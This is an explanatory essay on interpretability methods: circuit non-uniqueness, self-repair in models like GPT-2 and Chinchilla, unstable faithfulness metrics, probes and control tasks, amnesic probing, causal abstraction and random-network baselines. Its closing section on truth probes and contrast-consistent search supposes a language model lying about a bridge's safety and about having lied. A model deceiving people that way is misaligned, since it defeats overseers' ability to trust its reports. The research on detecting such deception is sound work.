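The most studied circuit in a language model is one in GPT-2 Small that identifies indirect objects. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model predicts "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which attention heads produce this answer. A search for a circuit usually has three steps:

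1. Researchers collect prompts for the task, plus corrupted versions that lack the information needed to answer. For this task, the corrupted prompts contain three different names, so no name appears twice and there is no right answer.
2. They ablate components one at a time and measure how much the answer changes. Often they *patch* a component, which means replacing its output with the output it gives on a corrupted prompt.
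3. They keep the components that matter and discard the rest.

To test the circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check whether what remains behaves like the full model. Wang and colleagues compared the logit of the right name with the logit of the other name in the prompt:

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference in the full model)

One circuit scored 87%. A high score shows that a circuit is nearly sufficient for the task, but another circuit might score just as well.

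*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which more than one circuit performs the task. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If you set either node to zero, the other still produces the right output. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore all perform the task perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one to choose, because {A} and {B} are the same size.

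A stricter test does help. Suppose X is 1 and you set A to 0. The full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit {A} outputs 0. The circuit {B} fails the same way when you set B to 0. Only {A, B} matches the full network under every such change.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to include the logic gates the network combines, such as AND and OR, and their locations in the network. There are two ways to search for such an explanation.

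One way to identify a circuit is to find a subset of the network that performs the task, then work out which algorithm it implements. Researchers tried this by running every subset of a network as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, with each neuron's gate consistent with the gates feeding into it. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

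One circuit can have many interpretations. A neuron outputs a range of numbers and a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1, so treating a neuron as a gate requires choosing a boundary between the outputs that count as 0 and those that count as 1. In another network of the same size, one neuron was a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are on) with a boundary of −0.003 and a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are off) with a boundary of 0.321. Each choice led to complete and consistent accounts of how the circuit computes XOR.

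The second way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test whether a neuron carries the value of "A or B", the researchers record its activation on one input, insert it into a run on a different input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms on the first network and found 159 ways to place the algorithms' values on neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. On the second network they tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and four fitted. One of the four was "at least one input is on, and not both". The same neuron always carried "not both", but either of two others could carry "at least one". Intervening inside the network, as this test does, therefore does not always leave a single explanation.

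Méloux and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of *identifiability*. In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters. If y = (a + b)x, no amount of data can determine a, because a = 1 and b = 2 make the same predictions as a = 2 and b = 1. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. Neither way of searching produced a unique explanation.

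The network may still have a single true explanation. If "performs the task" means "passes the test", the question's presupposition is false, because 85 subsets pass. If it means "is what the intact network uses", the question can still have a true answer that the test is too weak to pick out, as {A, B} was in the network with two copies. The counts may also exaggerate the disagreement, because a subset that passes may still pass with a useless neuron added, and the enumeration would count both as separate circuits. One could also say that the neuron above computes a quantity that depends on how many inputs are on, rather than NAND or NOR. In that case, the false assumption is that logic gates are the right units to look for.

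### Do larger networks have the same problem?

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with subsets and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. No network had only one explanation by the first search, and fewer than 2% did by the second. The first search's counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the larger subsets to save time.

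More encouragingly, networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have less room for spare circuits than a network that only computes XOR. XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass, because a circuit has to get only four input combinations right.

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 passing circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were as small as the XOR network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that real language models have many alternative circuits where they are uncertain about an answer and fewer where they are confident. The presupposition may therefore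 be closer to true for tasks that a model does well.

The answer also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers vary little between inputs, but the circuits for unrelated tasks share most of their MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons differ between tasks, but they also differ between inputs for the same task. So a task may have no single circuit at the level of neurons. It does have one at the coarser level, but researchers can learn little about that particular task from it.

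### When other components take over

Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads in the indirect-object circuit have backups, which began to do the same job when the researchers ablated the main heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, as it recalled facts.

They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. In most cases the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is unexpected because later layers may depend on the ablated one. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute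 more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the logit reduction that the ablation would otherwise have caused.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so encourages redundancy. But Chinchilla 7B has backups and was trained without dropout, so something else must be able to cause them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components.

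Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

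Some of the repair involves no backup at all. Before computing its logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number that reflects the stream's overall size, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If r is the old divisor over the new one, and the head's replacement adds nothing to the logit,

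change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit − r × direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and r = 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. For that share, the question "Which component took over?" falsely presupposes that one did.

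It is reasonable to ask either what a model loses without a component or what the component contributes, but the answers differ when the model self-repairs. If a hospital's generator starts whenever the mains supply fails, the hospital loses nothing when the mains is cut, even though the mains was powering the lights. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem about responsibility for a model's output, which could lie with the layer that normally has the effect or with the layers that compensate for its loss.

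Many circuit searches run into this problem because they remove one component at a time. In the network with two copies, removing either A or B alone has no effect, so such a search discards both and returns a circuit that cannot do the task. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one component at a time would find both, because either is enough to correct the output. But if the output needed A and B together, restoring only one would achieve nothing, while removing one at a time would find both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this contrast, which means that the circuit a search finds can depend on whether it removes or restores components.

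### What a circuit's score measures

The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit also depends on how the researchers tested it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test with other reasonable methods and got scores above 100% and below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Patching in activations from corrupted prompts instead of average activations tended to lower it, as did ablating at every token position.

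Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a perfect score of 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit in this example matches the model on average but not on either prompt, and Miller and colleagues found large variation of this kind in the real circuit.

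They then studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because researchers had compiled it from a program instead of training it. It calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections matters only because it carries the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. If you replace that connection's activations with those from another input, nothing changes, so by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. If you replace them with zeros, the model loses the positions and fails, so by this test it is. Automatic search methods had seemed to get this circuit wrong, but they found it perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

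Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the measure. In the indirect-object task, if researchers ablate with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name. Ablating with averages leaves that part running, so the circuit only has to include what the model uses to choose between names. The question wrongly assumes that "performs the task" has a single meaning, when it can refer to different tasks, each of which may have its own circuit.

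The circuit found also varies with the sample of examples used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 random resamples of a task's examples and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Overlap was about 0.8 when the researchers reworded the prompts, although *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that swapping in equivalent examples can change a circuit substantially.

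The search settings mattered even more in some cases. For a task in which Llama 3.2 1B Instruct has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two versions of the same method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections. Both circuits agreed with the full model on about 80% of inputs, but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086.

This is better evidence of multiple circuits than most of the study's results. On the indirect-object task, the circuits found in the same model disagreed with that model on about 70% of inputs or more, and differences between circuits that fail at a task do not show that several circuits can perform it. The researchers caution that unstable results are consistent with a lack of identifiability but do not prove it, because noise could also cause them. Some of the instability does seem to come from the model. When they calculated each connection's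 effect in GPT-2 Small exactly instead of approximating it, the effect still varied considerably between inputs.

### Does a circuit need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, including a pragmatic one that draws on philosophers such as van Fraassen. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do or lets someone control it, even if another explanation would have worked too.

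The pragmatic response is enough if the explanation is for steering a model, because any circuit that works will do. But someone who wants to stop a model from doing something needs to know about the alternatives, because in the network with two copies, disabling {A} leaves the behaviour intact.

Another response is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an alternative. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for the whole network, including a causal reason for leaving components out. They also suggest testing explanations against several standards at once. But they allow that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian,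 that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

Researchers can also change the question. "Which circuit scores highest on this measure, with this ablation, on these prompts?" fixes the meaning of "performs the task", though circuits may still tie. "Which circuits pass this test?" allows any number of answers. The 2025 study of sampling similarly proposes reporting a distribution over possible circuits. It also tentatively suggests requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 between resamples before calling a circuit stable.

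A third option is to ask what the passing circuits have in common. {A} and {B} share no components, but both copy the input. Real circuits don't always do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when looking for circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It contrasts this with work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the inputs and found different circuits that carried out the same computation. Whether two circuits count as doing the same thing also depends on how abstract the description is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that this makes interpretations non-unique, and asks when two of them are equivalent.

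### Training networks to have small circuits

Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are easier to isolate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, describes models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

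One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections, each a single weight. In an early MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

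The researchers also ran the opposite test, ablating only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. Unlike the usual test, this provides evidence against a complete backup elsewhere in the model, but it doesn't exclude other circuits that share some components with this one. The researchers removed by hand some unnecessary components that the search had left in, and they chose which circuits to examine closely by how simple they looked.

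A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Testing such predictions on new inputs can help researchers choose between explanations that fit the original prompts equally well.

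Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one. They used learned maps to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. This suggests that circuits in sparse models could help explain ordinary models, but the researchers call the result preliminary.

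*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. It also notes that one weight can be part of many circuits and contribute differently to each, so knowing what it does in one may not be enough to say what it does in another.

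## Does the network encode this property?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. For example, to find out whether BERT encodes parts of speech, researchers run many sentences through it, collect the list of numbers it produces for each word, and label each list with the word's part of speech. They label the list for "love" as a noun in "love is blind" and as a verb in "I love Paris". They train a probe on some of the lists and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, they usually conclude that BERT encodes parts of speech.

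"Does the network encode this property?" presupposes that "encodes" has a single meaning that doesn't depend on the decoder used to read the property out. It doesn't presuppose that exactly one neuron or layer encodes the property, because its only direct answers are "yes" and "no".

Suppose a layer has two neurons, each either 0 or 1, and the property is present when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer can classify all four. Someone who accepts only linear probes will therefore say that the layer doesn't fully encode the property, and someone who accepts any probe will say that it does. A bare "no" can mean either that nothing could recover the property or only that one kind of probe failed to.

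### Why an unrestricted probe tells us so little

One way to avoid this problem is to define "encodes" without mentioning a decoder. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, do this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If T is a word's part of speech and R is the network's representation of it, then

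I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the part of speech before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, H(T) is 1 bit. If the representation always determines which it is, H(T | R) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

A probe only estimates this quantity. Its errors put an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, and so a lower limit on the information. A more accurate probe gives a tighter limit, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate one available, however complex, although most researchers had preferred simple probes.

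The definition also has a surprising consequence. Let S be the sentence.

1. Processing cannot add information about the input. The network computes R from S alone, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. Assume that the network never produces the same representation for two different inputs. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because a representation is a list of real numbers and an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely.
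3. It is then possible in principle to work out the sentence from the representation. This is also a kind of processing, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
4. Therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The representation contains exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw sentence does. This is true of BERT and of any other network that satisfies the assumption, whatever it learned in training. An encrypted letter also contains everything the original does, however hard it is to read.

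If "encodes" means "has information about", the question has a true direct answer, but researchers could have given it without examining the network. Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in representations "nonsensical" on this definition. The question is not foolish in van Fraassen's sense, since a true answer exists, but it is a mistake to expect that answer to reveal something specific about the network. If "encodes" instead means "lets a probe of this kind succeed", the answer depends on both the network and the probe.

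Earlier researchers had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because on their definition there is no difference between the two. They add in a footnote that this assumes the "or" was meant to be exclusive. They don't use the logic of questions, but their objection is close to what a logician would say, which is that the question falsely presupposes that only one of its alternatives is true.

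The argument ignores rounding and concerns what an ideal probe could recover, not what a real one can learn from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues trained real probes in eleven languages and compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. BERT did better in only five of the languages. In theory BERT can't do worse than fastText, because its representation of a word also identifies the word, so the shortfalls must come from the difficulty of training the probes. Pimentel and colleagues suggest studying this difficulty directly, under the name "ease of extraction", but they don't define it.

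### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They randomly assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keep it the same in every sentence, so "walk" might always be labeled a determiner. These labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

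They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have done nearly as well on the real labels by memorizing. Which of ELMo's layers better represents parts of speech also depends on the measure. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

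Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own method, prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests in the same study indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described using the representation. A probe that has to memorize a lot needs a longer description, so a separate control task is less important.

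Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for parts of speech, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. Researchers also adapt the controls to whatever shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes for the study's main layers did better than the second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama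 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The survey says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This again treats encoding as independent of the decoder. A selective linear probe shows only that a linear probe can learn the property more easily than arbitrary labels for the same words.

### Is the information used?

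A probe can decode a property that the network never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it and checking whether BERT's behaviour changed. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final representation of each word, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until linear probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered representation to the part of BERT that predicts words. Since removing any directions could harm the predictions, they also tried removing the same number of random directions.

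The table gives their results for four of the six properties they studied. A dependency relation is a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word prediction after erasing the property | Word prediction after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
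| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Dependency relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Parts of speech clearly matter for word prediction. The starts of phrases are also easy to decode, but erasing them did not make predictions worse, so BERT doesn't seem to use them at this stage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it might use them in earlier layers. The result for dependency relations is less informative than it looks, because erasing them removed 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

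Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much erasing it hurt performance. Six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a property can be decodable without being important for a task.

Whether BERT uses a property also depends on the task. In the experiments above, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and erasing information about where phrases end did not lower its accuracy. During training, however, BERT mostly predicts hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing the same information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

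The choice of decoder matters here too. The procedure erases only what linear probes can find, so the property might survive in a form that requires a more complex probe. Elazar and colleagues write that the model can't be using the information if a probe does no better than chance, but this follows only if the probe can read everything that the rest of the model can. The removed directions may also carry other information. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased labels back and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the study with two newer erasure methods that should remove the property more precisely. Its rerun with the original method gave slightly different numbers but the same overall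 pattern.

### Does the network implement this algorithm?

A similar problem arises when researchers ask whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They often test this with an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's intermediate values. They then swap those numbers between runs on different inputs, as Méloux and colleagues did with the activations of single neurons, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network implemented the algorithm. An algorithm that passes this test for every swap is called a *causal abstraction* of the network.

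Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
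3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only swaps of values that some input or earlier swap can produce. The second condition is essentially the assumption Pimentel and colleagues made, and it plays a similar role. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and choose activations that make the network give the same output, so the computation credited to the network happens in the map.

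The third condition can fail in theory, because some networks have outputs that no pattern of activations in a given layer can produce. Sutter and colleagues say this seems rare in language models. They prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second condition, if one ignores rounding.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map, so they also tried to train one. They used the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and tested an algorithm whose one intermediate value records the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights almost perfectly, although these models cannot do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model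 had been trained, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

Sutter and colleagues also found that the match broke down when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data. In a smaller network, one algorithm never matched on more than about half of the tests, even with a non-linear map, probably because the map wasn't powerful enough. Requiring a map to work on new kinds of input could therefore exclude some spurious matches. Allowing only linear maps excludes more, but this is justified only if the network represents the relevant values linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that view for the indirect-object task but say they can't justify it formally.

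They compare their result to the debate about probes, but not to the logic of questions. The question "Does the network implement this algorithm?" presupposes that "implements" has a meaning independent of the alignment map, just as the probing question presupposes that "encodes" has a meaning independent of the probe.

### Methods that always find something

Suppose a researcher measures how strongly each of 1,000 neurons correlates with a property over 100 inputs, then reports the neuron with the highest score. Even if no neuron is related to the property, the strongest correlation among 1,000 independent neurons will typically be about 0.3, positive or negative. That would be strong evidence if the researcher had picked the neuron in advance, but it is expected by chance for the best of 1,000.

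For the question "Which neuron represents this property?", this procedure always returns a neuron and never "none of them", so the researcher won't find out if the question's presupposition is false. Any method that always returns a result has the same weakness. One remedy is to try the method on a case where the presupposition is known to be false and see whether the results differ.

In 2009, neuroscience researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, published in December 2025, argues that interpretability has the same problem, and uses networks with random weights in place of the salmon. In one example, probes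 could use the activations of a randomized BERT to predict whether a film review was positive.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument explains why this is possible. Even a random network usually gives different words different representations, so a probe can learn that the representation of "terrible" tends to occur in negative reviews. The probe does predict sentiment, but that isn't evidence that the network learned anything about it.

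*The Dead Salmons* proposes comparing each result with results from B randomized copies of the network:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The study used 20 random copies. If none matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one does, p is about 0.095 and the test fails. A failure could therefore simply mean there were too few copies.

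Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random networks. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, which already contain some geographical information, but probes on the trained model's last layers still did significantly better.

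### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also always return a dictionary of latents, whatever activations they are trained on. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomized versions of the same models. They then had a language model describe each latent and use the description to judge which words activated it. The descriptions often worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, particularly in the larger models.

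They also tested a trained model in which every occurrence of a word got a new random embedding. The descriptions then worked hardly better than chance. So the measure can detect when there is nothing consistent to describe, but it doesn't reliably detect whether the network has learned anything.

However, latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while latents from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network may preserve structure that is already in its input, in which case an autoencoder could be describing that structure correctly. Their result shows that a good average score for the descriptions isn't enough to establish that latents reflect learned computation, but it doesn't show that the latents of trained models are meaningless.

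Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed either its encoder or its decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the decoder's directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. On tests with real language models, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. The third version is not entirely random, though, because its directions can turn far enough to pick up a good deal of structure.

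Researchers can test whether an autoencoder finds the right features by simulating data whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues combined 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, even when such features exist.

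### Naming the decoder, the behaviour and the baseline

One could defend the original question by saying that the rest of the network is its natural decoder. Later layers mostly take weighted sums of a representation, so a linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for them. If everyone understands "encodes" to mean "makes available to a linear probe", the question has a settled meaning. But later layers can also combine several weighted sums and apply non-linear functions to them, so they may be able to extract information that a linear probe can't.

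A safer question specifies the decoder: "Can a linear probe decode part of speech from this layer?" The answer can be "no" even if the representation preserves the whole sentence. The question should also specify the baseline, because a probe may do better than guessing but no better than it would on a random network. Higher accuracy than on a random network suggests that training made the property easier to decode, while higher accuracy than on a control task suggests that the probe did more than memorize words.

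Whether the network uses this property to predict words is a separate question, and the answer can be different. Testing it requires erasing the property and comparing the damage to the network's predictions with the damage from removing random directions. *The Dead Salmons* found that probes for parts of speech did significantly better on BERT than on random networks only in the middle layers. But Elazar and colleagues found that erasing parts of speech from BERT's final representation severely damaged word prediction. The two studies used different texts and tags, so the comparison is rough, but the results are compatible. A word's identity usually indicates its part of speech, and even a random network preserves that identity. Training may therefore do little to make parts of speech easier to decode from the final layer, but BERT can still depend on them to predict words.

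## What does the model believe?

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. If a language model says that a bridge is safe and the bridge then collapses, the model may have lied or been mistaken. Its words are the same either way, so someone has to compare them with what the model believed. Asking the model is not enough, because a model that lied about the bridge could also lie about having lied. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, add that a model asked about its beliefs probably gives a reasonable answer of the kind its training favours, without examining its own activations. Many researchers therefore look for beliefs in the activations, using truth probes, which distinguish true statements from false ones.

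The question "What does the model believe about the bridge?" presupposes that the model has a belief-like state, and that this state is something other than a record of what people say or of which words are likely to come next (the assumption of existence). Every direct answer, such as "It believes that the bridge is safe" or "It believes that the bridge is unsafe", implies this. The question also presupposes that the model has one view of the bridge, which stays the same across contexts (the assumption of uniqueness). Answering "no" to the yes-or-no version, "Does the model believe that the bridge is safe?", could mean that the model believes the bridge is unsafe, that it has no view, or that it has no beliefs at all.

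The researchers in this debate do not use the logic of questions, though several point out hidden assumptions in one another's methods. So far they have shown that particular methods fail to find beliefs, but not that models have no beliefs. The question's presuppositions are therefore disputed but have not been refuted.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without training the probe on labels of which statements are true, since human labels would be of little use where people cannot judge the answers. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and argued that few other features of a model are likely to share this logical property. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

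1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two texts from it, one answering "Yes" and the other "No".
2. Run both through the model and record the activations. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to turn the two sets of activations into probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
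4. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and read a result above 0.5 as "yes".

Training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalizes such a probe. The second term is 0.25 in that case and zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.04. The formula does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

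Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels got 83.7%. The most suggestive result came from UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of its outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but that of CCS did not fall. CCS seemed to detect knowledge in the model even when its outputs were wrong.

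### Other features that pass the same test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that truth is not the only property that can minimize the CCS penalty. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the penalty is zero. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, shows that for any probe and any choice of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same penalty.

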